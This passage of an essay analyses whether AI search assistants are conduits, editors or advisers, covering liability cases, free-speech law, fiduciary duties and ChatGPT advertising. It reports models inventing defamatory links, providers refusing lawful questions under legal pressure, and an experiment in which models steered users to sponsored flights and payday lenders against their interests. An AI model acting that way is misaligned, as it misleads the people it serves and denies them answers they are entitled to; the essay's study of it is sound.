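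A synthesis can also join facts that don't belong together. In the Munich case (LG München I, 2026), an overview answered "yes" to the suggestion that a publishing house was involved in scams. It had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected them. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. Google pointed out that customers had complained online about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, so parts of the text may have had some basis on the web, but the connection to the other companies did not.

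A conduit's defence is always that someone else said it. A quotation or a faithful summary has an original source to whom anyone with a complaint can take it, but a connection the AI invented does not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar distinction for Section 230. According to its *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), the law protects a company whose AI "simply aggregates existing information", even if the information is defamatory, but not one whose AI fabricates harmful content. EFF concedes that there is a large grey area in between. An accurate synthesis like the one about the library falls into it, because the facts were already on the web but the conclusion was not.

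Defenders can reply that a mistake doesn't change what a service is. A telegraph operator who garbles a message hasn't become its author, and Google makes much the same point with its phrase "narrow errors". This reply is fair if errors are rare and look like garbling, which the recipient of a telegram can usually spot and ask the sender about. It works less well for the Munich overview, which was fluent, had its own headings and ended with advice on what to do about the alleged scam. The two courts disagreed about Google, but they were also judging different kinds of text. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the Berlin texts mostly stayed within the search results, whereas the Munich ones went beyond them.

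The conduit description fits worst when an answer has no source. Inserra's paper reports the argument that even such an answer is "essentially a complex summary of previous knowledge", because the model learned everything from text that people wrote. That is true, but it's also true of a doctor who has read many medical journals, and nobody calls the doctor a conduit for the journals. The voter and the company also can't name the person whose speech the assistant is supposedly passing on.

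Google does not defend this end of the spectrum either. In the company's 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, its head of search said that overviews differ from chatbots because they don't simply generate text from training data and show only information "backed up by top web results". If that is what makes an overview a search tool, a chatbot that answers from training alone isn't one. Google's help page also tells users that generative AI learns patterns from data and uses them "to create something new", which is in tension with the rest of the company's defence.

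### Three claims about neutrality

People who call assistants neutral conduits may mean that assistants are neutral in fact, that developers should try to make them neutral, or that the law should treat them as if they were. These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold any one without the others.

Whether assistants are neutral in practice has to be measured. Google's statement is not evidence on this point, because "designed to reflect" describes an aim, and an overview with that aim can still link a publisher to a scam.

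Whether developers should aim for neutrality is a question about values, and Phillips-Brown's argument about relevance complicates it. A developer can refuse to favour its advertisers or its preferred party, but it still has to decide how much space to give each of six candidates. Aiming for neutrality also doesn't imply legal immunity, since a government could require assistants to be even-handed and still hold their developers liable for false statements.

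The legal claim matters most to companies and depends least on whether assistants are actually neutral. In the *60 Minutes* case, courts protected the television stations even though the stations could have edited the programme, because requiring them to check everything would have been unworkable. Inserra goes further and wants Congress to state explicitly that platforms need not be neutral to get Section 230's protection. On this view, an assistant's political lean has no bearing on whether its developer should be liable for what it writes.

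In 2023, Miers argued that ChatGPT works much like an ordinary search engine and that the law therefore protects it. By January 2026, she was telling Reason in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that chatbots generate speech expressing "the developers' own editorial framing", so Section 230 does not protect their providers. She still thinks providers will need immunity, but a new kind written for generative AI. Because she no longer describes assistants as conduits, her case for immunity now has to rest on the consequences of liability.

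### What liability might do to lawful answers

The argument about consequences starts from the fact that AI assistants give too many answers for providers to check each one before a user sees it. No known method makes every answer correct, so a provider liable for each error will face some lawsuits however careful it is.

Even a lawsuit that the provider wins is expensive. Inserra, citing the start-up group Engine, says getting a case dismissed at the outset costs about $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. As an invented example, suppose a provider earns one cent from an answer, and questions of that kind carry a one-in-ten-million chance of a suit that costs $100,000. The expected legal cost is also one cent ($100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.01), so the provider makes nothing by answering. The voter may value the answer at far more than a cent, but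 the provider doesn't collect that value, so it has little reason to take the risk.

The provider then refuses the risky questions, including many it could have answered lawfully. It would probably refuse questions about named people and businesses first, because they are the ones who sue. Our voter would get a link to the council's website and no information about the candidates.

Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, believes that Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT. But in a passage Miers quotes, he warned that without protection, companies would censor legitimate speech and start-ups would struggle with legal costs that Google and Microsoft can afford. Some providers might also leave whole countries. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), points out that Google could remove AI Overviews from Germany and still have a search engine there.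 A chatbot company could not remove generated answers and keep operating, because they are its whole service.

The best evidence for over-removal comes from FOSTA, a 2018 US law that took away Section 230's protection for content related to sex trafficking and prostitution. Inserra reports that platforms responded by removing lawful material, including sex education and sex workers' discussions of dangerous clients, and that some sites closed. AI companies have restricted answers under much weaker pressure. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, many limited what their products would generate after public criticism, and some ruled out political or controversial content entirely.

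FOSTA is an imperfect guide, though, because an AI company has more options than a platform that hosts a risky post, which can leave the post up or take it down but can't sensibly rewrite it. An AI company can change how its system writes, for example by checking a draft against its source pages and cutting only the sentences that none of them supports. Google's later overviews about the Munich publisher gave a better answer rather than a refusal, warning users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered nothing to support this.

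The evidence on small companies is thinner. Inserra cites a 2019 study in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which have weaker legal protection. Music start-ups also have to license songs from record companies, which could explain much of the gap. Legal costs are probably a greater burden for a firm with ten employees than for Google, but nobody has shown how many AI search companies would close.

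In a 2023 essay, Miers also predicted that companies without immunity might stop building guardrails. That was a danger for message boards in the 1990s, when a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable because it had tried to moderate its users' posts. It is less of a danger for assistants, because if a company is liable for the text whether or not it tries to prevent harm, guardrails reduce its legal risk.

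Immunity would also harm people whom the answers describe. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, warned that full immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with no recourse against anyone. This matters little when the assistant quotes a statement, since the victim can sue whoever wrote it, but there is nobody else to sue when the assistant invents a connection. The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest for the answers that most resemble search results, and it weakens as the assistant adds more of its own content.

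Several proposals would keep only part of the protection. Miers would excuse developers who took reasonable precautions that a user deliberately got around. That rule would cover the lie about Tony Danza but not the Munich overview. Cistulli (2026) would scale a company's obligations to its capacity, so start-ups would have lighter ones. This would help with the worry about small firms, but a false accusation from a start-up's assistant can do just as much harm to the person it names.

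## The view that AI assistants are editors or authors

A company can't excuse itself as a conduit once its assistant's answer contains something that nobody else published. The editor or author view starts from this point and treats the company much like a newspaper. Most supporters reach this view by comparing assistants with search engines.

### The argument from search engines

The comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

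1. Search engines shaped what people found, because they chose which pages to rank first and people rarely looked further.
2. An assistant that searches the web also chooses among pages, and it shows the user less of what it passed over.
3. The assistant then words the answer, decides how much weight each source gets and frames the question.
4. So an assistant shapes what people find at least as much as a search engine did.

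The research on search-engine bias supports the first premise, and the way AI search works supports the other two. But the conclusion goes a little further than the premises, because it assumes that the extra steps don't cancel out the effect of the ranking. Suppose the ranking puts the two largest parties' manifestos first and an independent's homepage twenty-third. An assistant instructed to cover everyone on the ballot could find that homepage and give all six candidates one sentence each. A voter with a list of links would probably have opened two or three pages and stopped. The premises therefore show that the developer has more control over what the voter reads, but not that the voter gets a more one-sided view of the candidates.

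Influence is also different from authorship. A town planner who moves a bus stop influences which shops people visit without expressing an opinion of the shops. The argument from search engines is about influence, so calling the company an author requires a further reason.

### What a single answer closes off

The information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender made an early version of the argument in papers from 2022 and 2024. Bender summarised it in a series of posts in November 2024. She wrote that when a system supplies "the answer", users lose the chance to refine their question and to see how different sources treat it. She thought this would be true even if the system were reliably right.

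If our voter had read the council's notice, the newspaper's report and an independent's homepage, they might have noticed that the newspaper barely mentions the independents, or realised that the important question is who controls the library's budget. An accurate 150-word answer could leave out both points.

Bender also suggested that a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and check it less. But in 100 answers, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one makes 50. Even if users of the better system caught none of its errors, users of the worse one would have to catch more than 90% of theirs to miss fewer. The better system could still do more harm overall if people asked it far more questions, which they well might.

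*Musings About the Future of Search* (2024) offers a possible reply to the main argument by describing documents as second-best substitutes for asking someone who knows. Experts had limited time, so people wrote knowledge down, and readers had to find the document closest to their question. Even the closest match often differed in some key assumption or detail. On this view, comparing sources was a chore that came with relying on documents, and a voter who could question all six candidates in person would gladly skip it.

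The reply works well for questions with a settled answer, such as the date of polling day. It works less well when the sources disagree, because the voter then also needs to know who disagrees with whom. A voter who questions a candidate in person also knows whose answer they are getting.

That loss of the speaker is central to Nora Lindemann's idea of "sealed knowledges". Hartree Law explains in a short forum post that the term concerns questions with several meaningful answers, where a chatbot's single, fluent paragraph makes the other answers harder to reach. Bruns (2025), in *Understanding the Relationality of LLMs in Online Search*, reported on a talk in which Lindemann treated knowledge as belonging to particular people in particular situations. Language models detach it from them. For example, a tenant in a damp flat and the landlord who owns it may both know a lot about the council's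 housing policy, but "residents have mixed views on the policy" doesn't show which of them knows what.

*Zero click* makes the related argument that when answers don't prominently show their sources, they displace the people who wrote the material and further marginalize less dominant kinds of knowledge.

Sealing is a matter of degree. A list of ten links can also hide the fact that a question has several answers, as data voids show, and an assistant can name the people who disagree and link to each of them. But links help only readers who follow them, and Lindemann noted in the talk that users are much less likely to follow the sources of an AI answer. So the argument is good evidence against one way of writing answers, but it doesn't show that every AI answer has to be written that way.

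### Voice and slant

An assistant also chooses a tone, which affects how authoritative its answer seems. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, studied this as cognitive authority, the influence that people grant to a source because they consider it expert. In June 2023 they put 48 queries about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media to several assistants every day for a week, then analysed the rhetoric of 672 answers from Bing Chat (now Copilot) and Perplexity.

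Li and Sinnamon concluded that Bing Chat took the role of an "authoritative knower" and Perplexity that of an intermediary. Bing Chat referred to itself as "I" in 81% of its answers, while Perplexity attributed its claims to search results or other authorities in 86%. Statements about the assistant's own limits were rare, appearing in 0.3% of Bing Chat's answers and 2.4% of Perplexity's.

Both products have changed a lot since then, so the percentages are out of date. But the contrast shows that a developer can make an assistant sound like an author or a conduit, and that how it sounds is poor evidence of which it is, since a model also wrote the sentences in which Perplexity deferred to its search results.

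Li and Sinnamon found essay-writing services and a high school biology assignment among the sources AI search cited. A reader could skip such a page in a ranked list, but in a written answer each source becomes part of the text. They therefore thought every source used in AI search should meet a higher standard than those in a ranked list.

An answer can be slanted even when its sources are good and its sentences are accurate. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, Communications of the ACM, 2025) defines communication bias as the "expression, amplification, and systematic favoring" of certain social, cultural or political perspectives in a model's output, in ways that can affect users' beliefs. The paper distinguishes it from data bias (skewed training data), which may cause it, and from automation bias (people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them),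 which may make it worse.

Their definition covers claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false, and choices between true claims. An assistant could tell the voter that four of the six candidates oppose closing the library, or that two of the six have not promised to keep it open. Both statements could be accurate and pass a fact-check, but they leave different impressions.

One such sentence is not enough to establish communication bias, because the favouring has to be systematic. An auditor would need many answers and, as with search results, a baseline to compare them with.

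Kuenzler and Schmid want more competition between assistants and continuing oversight of how companies design them, because rules against illegal content catch subtle slants only by accident. Competition would help less if most people stuck to one assistant, since each person would still see only one of the available slants.

In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) argue that AI companies do editorial work when they develop their systems. They say AI search blurs the line between finding information and generating it. A platform can take down an existing post, but an AI company has to prevent or redirect a bad answer as the model produces it. Companies do this partly by "moderating behavior", through choices about training data, fine-tuning and general guidelines, and partly by "moderating content", through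 filters and added instructions once the product is in use. Çetin and colleagues argue that such choices should become matters of democratic debate as these systems come between citizens and information.

### Power or expression

Kuenzler and Schmid, like Çetin and colleagues, treat shaping what people find as a kind of power and infer that the companies that hold it should have duties. In the United States, the same premise can support the opposite policy. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech from the government, including an editor's freedom to decide what to publish. If an assistant's answer is editorial expression, the amendment may protect it from the duties that its critics want.

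If a law required AI assistants to give at least 25 words to every candidate on a ballot, people who see shaping what others find as a form of power would call it a modest duty of fairness. Those who see such shaping as expression would think of *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made newspapers give political candidates space to reply to critical editorials.

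Search companies have used the second argument successfully for more than 20 years. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit by Search King, which sold advertising on other people's websites and had sued Google for cutting its PageRank score. The court treated the score as Google's opinion of a site's importance, which nobody could prove false. In a 2012 white paper that Google commissioned, Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk extended the point to search results in general, arguing that search engines, like newspapers, decide what to present, how to arrange it and what counts as useful information.

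*Zhang v. Baidu* (2014) showed how much treating a search engine as an editor could protect it. Self-described promoters of democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu in New York, alleging that it had hidden their websites at the Chinese government's request. The court dismissed the case, comparing Baidu's choices to a newspaper editor's decision about which stories to run. It relied on *Tornillo* and on a case about parade organisers who didn't want to include a group whose message they rejected.

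A court in Florida went further in 2017. Google had manually removed 231 websites belonging to clients of e-ventures, a firm that tried to raise their search rankings. The court at first let part of the case continue because e-ventures alleged that Google acted to harm a competitor. It later held that the First Amendment protected Google's decisions whether they were "fair or unfair, or motivated by profit or altruism".

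*Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage* (Whitney and Simpson, 2019) notes that e-ventures had complained about Google's public statements that its results reflected the content available on the web and that it did not censor them. In court, Google defended the removals as its own editorial judgements. Whitney and Simpson accuse technology companies of "trying to have it both ways" by posing as neutral conduits when taking responsibility for content would hurt them, while seeking the legal privileges of editors. Newspapers, by contrast, generally stand by what they print. Google's statement about AI Overviews after the Munich ruling closely resembles the ones e-ventures objected to.

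The Supreme Court came closer to the issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. The majority wrote that a private company engages in expression when it compiles other people's content into a product of its own. It added that a company that objects to hosting others' speech has no First Amendment claim unless it is itself expressing something. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws could stand.

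Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed AI in a separate opinion. An algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular position carries out a choice made by people at the company. But Barrett was unsure whether any human makes an expressive choice when those people tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide what is hateful.

### Who speaks in an AI answer

Scholars who think the First Amendment protects AI output disagree about whose speech it is. The law professor Peter Salib summarises their positions in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Volokh, Lemley and Henderson attribute the output, in many common cases, to the system's creators. Lamo and Calo attribute it to the system's programmers, and Sunstein attributes it to the user. Massaro and Norton think a sufficiently advanced AI system might have its own speech rights.

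Salib rejects all these positions because he thinks nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through the output. The maker of a political video game has a message and works to keep the game consistent with it, whereas the makers of a general language model want it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which probably no engineer at OpenAI knows anything about. Training a model to behave well doesn't make its answers the company's message either. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the child isn't speaking for the mother, who may dislike Jennifer.

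In this account, users do not author the text they request either. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, the poem and any mistake in it about the recipe are Betty's. Amber can later adopt the poem by reciting it in the street. The AI system currently has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights depend on those of the people in it.

If Salib is right, AI assistants have a weaker claim to free speech protection than search engines do. The law professor Stuart Benjamin defended search results as speech because a ranking based on links conveys its makers' view that links indicate quality. Tim Wu answered that search engines are built to do something rather than say something. Benjamin himself accepted that protection could end when an algorithm no longer reflects people's decisions about what to produce. An assistant has more influence than a ranking over what the voter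 reads, but people at the company may have had less to do with any particular sentence.

Salib's argument is most convincing for a sentence about an independent candidate's library pledge that nobody at the company had heard of. It is less convincing when the developer has decided on a response in advance, such as sending every election question to an official website. People made that choice, and the model carries it out much as Barrett's first algorithm does. Miers's 2026 view that chatbots express their developers' framing goes further. Salib allows that training a model might itself be expressive, but he treats whether its outputs are expressive as a separate question.

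The First Amendment also protects people's interest in receiving speech, so those who want AI output protected don't need to identify a speaker. Barthold has pointed out, for example, that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who never had First Amendment rights. His *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

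Salib agrees that listeners have rights but says the courts protect them less strictly than speakers' rights. If an answer is someone's protected speech, a law that restricts it because of its content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored. If the answer is unprotected speech that people wish to hear, a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest is enough. If the answer is a tool for producing speech, an intermediate test applies.

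The hypothetical 25-word law would be much more likely to survive under the weaker tests, but so might a law that kept assistants from discussing some political subject. Salib was writing mainly about outputs that could help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a computer network, where a permissive test is obviously attractive. Such a test is harder to defend for election information, because the officials who write the rules are often candidates themselves.

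### *Garcia* and what followed

The best-known ruling on the question came in a case about a companion chatbot. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose service lets users talk to AI characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, as an earlier court had let a beer seller do for its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media posts without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. Conway thought the output looked more like Barrett's second example, in which a model makes the decisions.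 She let most of the claims go forward, including product-liability claims about features such as missing age checks.

The order did not hold that AI output is unprotected, though its critics thought it came too close. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, said the order was mistaken. The free-speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called the court's approach "unduly narrow and dismissive" and argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. The parties settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener’s First Amendment*, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

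The same article contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case decided the same month, in which a court applied ordinary defamation law as though ChatGPT's output were a publisher's speech. This helped OpenAI because US law makes it hard for public figures to win libel suits against publishers.

Later disputes have not settled the matter. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies in a case about online speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, reports that the court protected decisions to block speech but not to recommend it. If courts applied that distinction to assistants, a refusal to discuss a candidate might be better protected than a suggestion to read the candidate's manifesto, which would be an odd result if the aim is to inform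 voters better.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the case of a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. She has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. Like *Garcia*, the case concerns a much graver harm than a slanted answer about a library, and a court could decide it without saying much about AI search.

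### If every intermediary shapes

A sceptic could reply that every intermediary shapes what people find, so the fact that assistants do it proves very little. A librarian chooses which books to display, and an alphabetical telephone directory favours firms with names like A1 Taxis.

Whitney and Simpson use a similar point against the companies. They observe that the retailer Target also selects items, arranges them and conveys through its store layout which ones customers might find useful. If that were enough to make something speech, shop layouts would qualify. They accept that search engines can't avoid making decisions about ranking, but deny that free speech must therefore protect every method. The sceptic's point weakens the case for both policies, since shaping alone is too common to justify either special protection or special duties.

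How much the choices matter and whether users can see past them can justify different treatment. Users of an alphabetical directory know how it is ordered and can start anywhere in it, while users of AI search don't know how the sources were chosen and may not know what is missing. The choices can also change the sources considerably. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 37% of the web domains in AI search results were absent from the traditional search results used for comparison. This doesn't show that the new sources were worse, but it does show that switching to AI search changes the sources as well as the format.

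Whitney and Simpson's larger objection is that courts have been choosing between analogies without a reason to prefer one. A search engine is somewhat like a newspaper, but it is also somewhat like a shopping centre, and somewhat like a doctor or lawyer. In 1980 the Supreme Court let California require a shopping centre to admit students collecting signatures, partly because nobody would mistake their views for the owner's, and the law routinely regulates what doctors and lawyers say to patients and clients. Calling a search engine a conduit or an editor does not settle how the law should treat it until someone explains which similarities matter, which requires an account of what free speech is for.

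They try out two such accounts. On the first, free speech exists so that citizens can take part in governing themselves, and it specially protects communication about public affairs. On the second, which they take from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, free speech protects people's freedom to develop their thoughts and convey them to others. Both accounts would cover some of what a search engine does but leave out much of its commercial activity.

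Whitney and Simpson were writing before AI assistants became common, but their method also works for the answer given to the voter. Under Shiffrin's theory, the 25-word law looks fairly harmless. It helps six people get their thoughts to voters, and it overrides the thoughts of people at the company only if someone there had decided what the answer should leave out. The result under the self-government theory is less clear. Better information about candidates serves the theory's purpose, but an answer about an election is also the kind of communication it is most meant to protect from government control. A law that stopped an assistant from hiding the competitors of its developer's shopping service would be easier to defend, because neither theory gives much protection to a company's commercial decisions.

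## The view that AI assistants are advisers to their users

An assistant that hid its developer's competitors would let down the shopper as well as the competitors. The conduit view is mainly about websites that want to reach an audience, and the editor view is mainly about the company that chooses among them, so the person searching plays a small part in both. In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann objected that both views treat people who search as a passive audience. He saw them as active listeners who look for the speech they want, and he thought the law should treat a search engine as an adviser that helps them find it.

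*What to Do About Google?*, a shorter version of the argument published in Communications of the ACM, compares the search engine to a hotel concierge. Food critics may agree that a French restaurant called Le Snoot is the best in town, but a guest who wants a grilled cheese sandwich is better off at Dave's Diner. A law that put Le Snoot first for everyone would make the concierge less useful. But guests would have good reason to be angry if the concierge recommended Le Snoot only because of a bribe from its chef.

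Grimmelmann concluded that the law should ensure that users have access to high-quality search engines and that those search engines are loyal to them. Nobody can sort through the web unaided, so a rule that makes search engines worse also makes it harder for people to find what they want to hear. Users also need loyalty because they can't check a search engine's advice against everything it left out.

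In *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), he added that a law that inserts speech into people's results compels the company to speak and also compels those people to listen. The hypothetical 25-word law would do this to a voter who asked only which candidates would restore a bus route. It would add little for a voter who asked who was standing, because a loyal assistant would cover all six candidates anyway.

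That essay covers intermediaries that carry other people's speech and sets aside the intermediaries' own speech. An AI answer combines both, so the legal argument doesn't automatically apply to it. The comparison with a concierge applies more easily, because a concierge also answers in their own words instead of handing over a list.

### The loyalty test

In a blog post, *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), Grimmelmann described the test as whether the engine is "deliberately underplaying its hand" by returning results that it rates as less relevant than others it has found. Like his attack on search neutrality, the test assumes that no ranking is objectively correct. But whether an engine shows users its best estimate of what they will find relevant is a question of fact.

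Suppose a user asks an assistant for a quiet hotel near the station. The assistant estimates that hotel A has a 90% chance of suiting this user and hotel B has a 60% chance, but it recommends B because B paid. By its own estimates, 30 fewer of every 100 such users would get a hotel that suits them. A regulator can identify the problem without judging the hotels itself, by showing that the assistant rated A higher but presented B as its best suggestion.

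| Case | Assistant's ratings | What the user reads | Is the user misled about the assistant's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed payment | A 0.9, B 0.6 | B is the best choice for you. | Yes |
| Disclosed payment, hidden judgement | A 0.9, B 0.6 | I recommend B, which is a sponsor. | Probably |
| Disclosed payment and judgement | A 0.9, B 0.6 | A suits you best. B paid to appear here. | No |
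| Honest mistake | A 0.6, B 0.9 | B is the best choice for you. | No |

The second case is harder to judge because the user learns that B paid but not that the assistant prefers A, and could reasonably assume that B is both a sponsor and the best hotel. The 2014 version of the test prohibits deliberately misleading users, so the outcome depends on what users take the label to mean. Under the 2025 version, an engine is disloyal when its results differ from its own judgement of relevance, which would count against recommending B even with a label. Grimmelmann accepts labelled advertising in the same essay, so he presumably means only the results that an engine presents as its own.

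In the fourth case, the assistant relied on old reviews and missed the building site next door to B. The user ends up in the same bad hotel as in the first case, though the assistant was not disloyal. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet raised this problem at a workshop on a draft of the article, described in *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3* (2013). If a thermometer shows scalding water as warm, it doesn't matter to the person who gets burned whether anyone was insincere. Ordinary advisers owe care as well as loyalty, so a doctor who sincerely prescribes the wrong drug may still be negligent. A rule for assistants would need to include a duty of care to cover this case.

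At the same workshop, Jane Bambauer, another law professor, asked whether Google would ever fail the loyalty test and whether anyone would know if it did. A search engine computes scores that an investigator could demand to see, but a language model can call B the best choice without storing a score that shows A rated higher. An investigator would have to question the model repeatedly, with and without the sponsor's payment mentioned in its instructions, and compare the answers.

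The test is fairly lenient towards companies that promote their own services. When the US Federal Trade Commission dropped its search-bias investigation in January 2013, it concluded that Google's changes "could plausibly be viewed as an improvement" in its results. Grimmelmann thought the Commission had asked the right question, since Google could reasonably believe that people looking for flights would welcome its flight search at the top. The European Commission instead decided its Google Shopping case on how Google treated its rivals. By 2025 Grimmelmann was also defending a rule that a search engine may not favour content merely because the content is its own, or must at least let users switch that preference off.

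### Four ways to serve a user

People who agree that an assistant should be loyal to its users can still disagree about what serving them means. Coghlan and colleagues describe four models of a good search engine, adapted from a well-known account of how doctors might treat patients. They range from doing what the user asks to doing what is good for the user or society.

For the search "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans", the Customer Servant returns pages that match those words, without trying to infer what the user is looking for. The Librarian also uses clues such as location and earlier searches, so it might offer a worried parent a health service's page and a regular reader of conspiracy sites another conspiracy site. The Journalist adds the facts and arguments needed for a basic understanding, including a rebuttal of the claim. The Teacher goes further and may hide relevant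 pages that it classes as false or harmful. It might fill the first few pages of results with expert information about vaccines and explanations of where the conspiracy theory came from.

Grimmelmann's adviser is closest to the Librarian, the category in which Coghlan and colleagues place most web search. They argue that some systems built on language models behave more like the Teacher, because they answer directly, ignore much of the available information and avoid morally problematic content. They add that these systems can also make things up.

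This describes a tendency of early products more than a necessary feature of the technology. An assistant can ask whether the user wants a summary of the research or the origin of the rumour, as a good librarian would. But the risk of paternalism is greater in a written answer than in a list of search results, where pages that a Teacher dislikes usually still appear further down.

Coghlan and colleagues suggest the name Corporate Lackey for a fifth model, an engine that serves its owner's advertising interests, but they deliberately left it out. Legal scholars have given that possibility more attention.

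### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, is legally required to act in another person's interests, usually because that person has to trust them and can't easily check their work. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending the idea to online companies that collect large amounts of personal information, which would owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. He argued that such duties could be compatible with free speech, since the law already limits what professionals may do with their clients' secrets.

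Balkin did not want these companies to owe everything a doctor owes. They could still make money from advertising, but they could not win people's trust and then use their information against them. Grimmelmann similarly wanted strong privacy protection for search histories, some of which had served as evidence in murder trials, and he thought the duty of loyalty was weaker where advice isn't personalised. By that standard, an assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations owes more than a site that shows everyone the same restaurant reviews. That standard also partly answers another question Bambauer raised, whether a theory based on trust would make the review site Yelp a fiduciary too.

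Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that the directors of a typical American technology company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They also thought that a company that makes most of its money from targeted advertising could not be truly loyal to users, just as nobody would trust a doctor who earned most of his income by helping other businesses market to patients. A strict duty would therefore forbid the business model, and a loose one would change little while making the company look trustworthy. They worried that the idea would draw attention away from the companies' market power.

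The point about shareholders is weaker than the point about advertising. Directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, and a duty to users would be part of the law. The conflict over advertising remains, though it affects companies differently. A developer that makes its money from subscriptions still has reasons to keep people using its product, but no hotel is paying it to recommend B.

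### Advertising inside assistants

ChatGPT launched without ads. OpenAI started testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad income at an annual rate of $1 billion. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is less than a dollar per user a year, which gives the company an incentive to earn more from each of them.

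OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers, which it optimises for what is "most helpful to you". It labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. This matches the third case in the table, where the assistant recommends A and B appears below it as an ad. During the test, ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics, so our voter should have seen none.

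The promise covers the content of the answer, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from using what people tell ChatGPT to decide which ads they see. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and reactions to earlier ads, though users can turn personalisation off. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. A duty of confidentiality would probably allow this because the information stays with OpenAI. Whether a duty of loyalty allows it depends on how OpenAI uses the information. An ad for a meal kit next to a recipe seems harmless, but an ad for an expensive loan, timed to reach someone who has just mentioned being short of money, would be much harder to defend.

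ChatGPT's ad system has also become more elaborate. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs auctions for the ad space. In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser, and needs to notice that they are now talking to a seller's representative instead of the assistant.

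Advertising also puts Grimmelmann's two demands in conflict. OpenAI says ads pay for free access, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription. But the people with free access are then the ones whose adviser also earns money from advertisers. They can opt out of ads on the free plan only by accepting fewer messages a day.

Outsiders can't easily check whether an assistant's answers stay independent, but researchers have tested this in experiments. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a model works for a travel site with airline sponsors. The user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with a range of 17% to 81%.

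When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. This suggests that the models could identify the better flight for the user but often recommended the other one anyway, which is close to Grimmelmann's idea of underplaying a hand. Asking for a table helps only people who know to do it, and it wouldn't help much in a second experiment, where the models had instructions to promote payday lenders. The ten models named a lender or this type of loan to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. Most of the models were small, and the flight test offered only two options, so the rates don't predict what a leading commercial assistant would do. They do show that a few lines of instructions can be enough to make a model sell to users rather than advise them.

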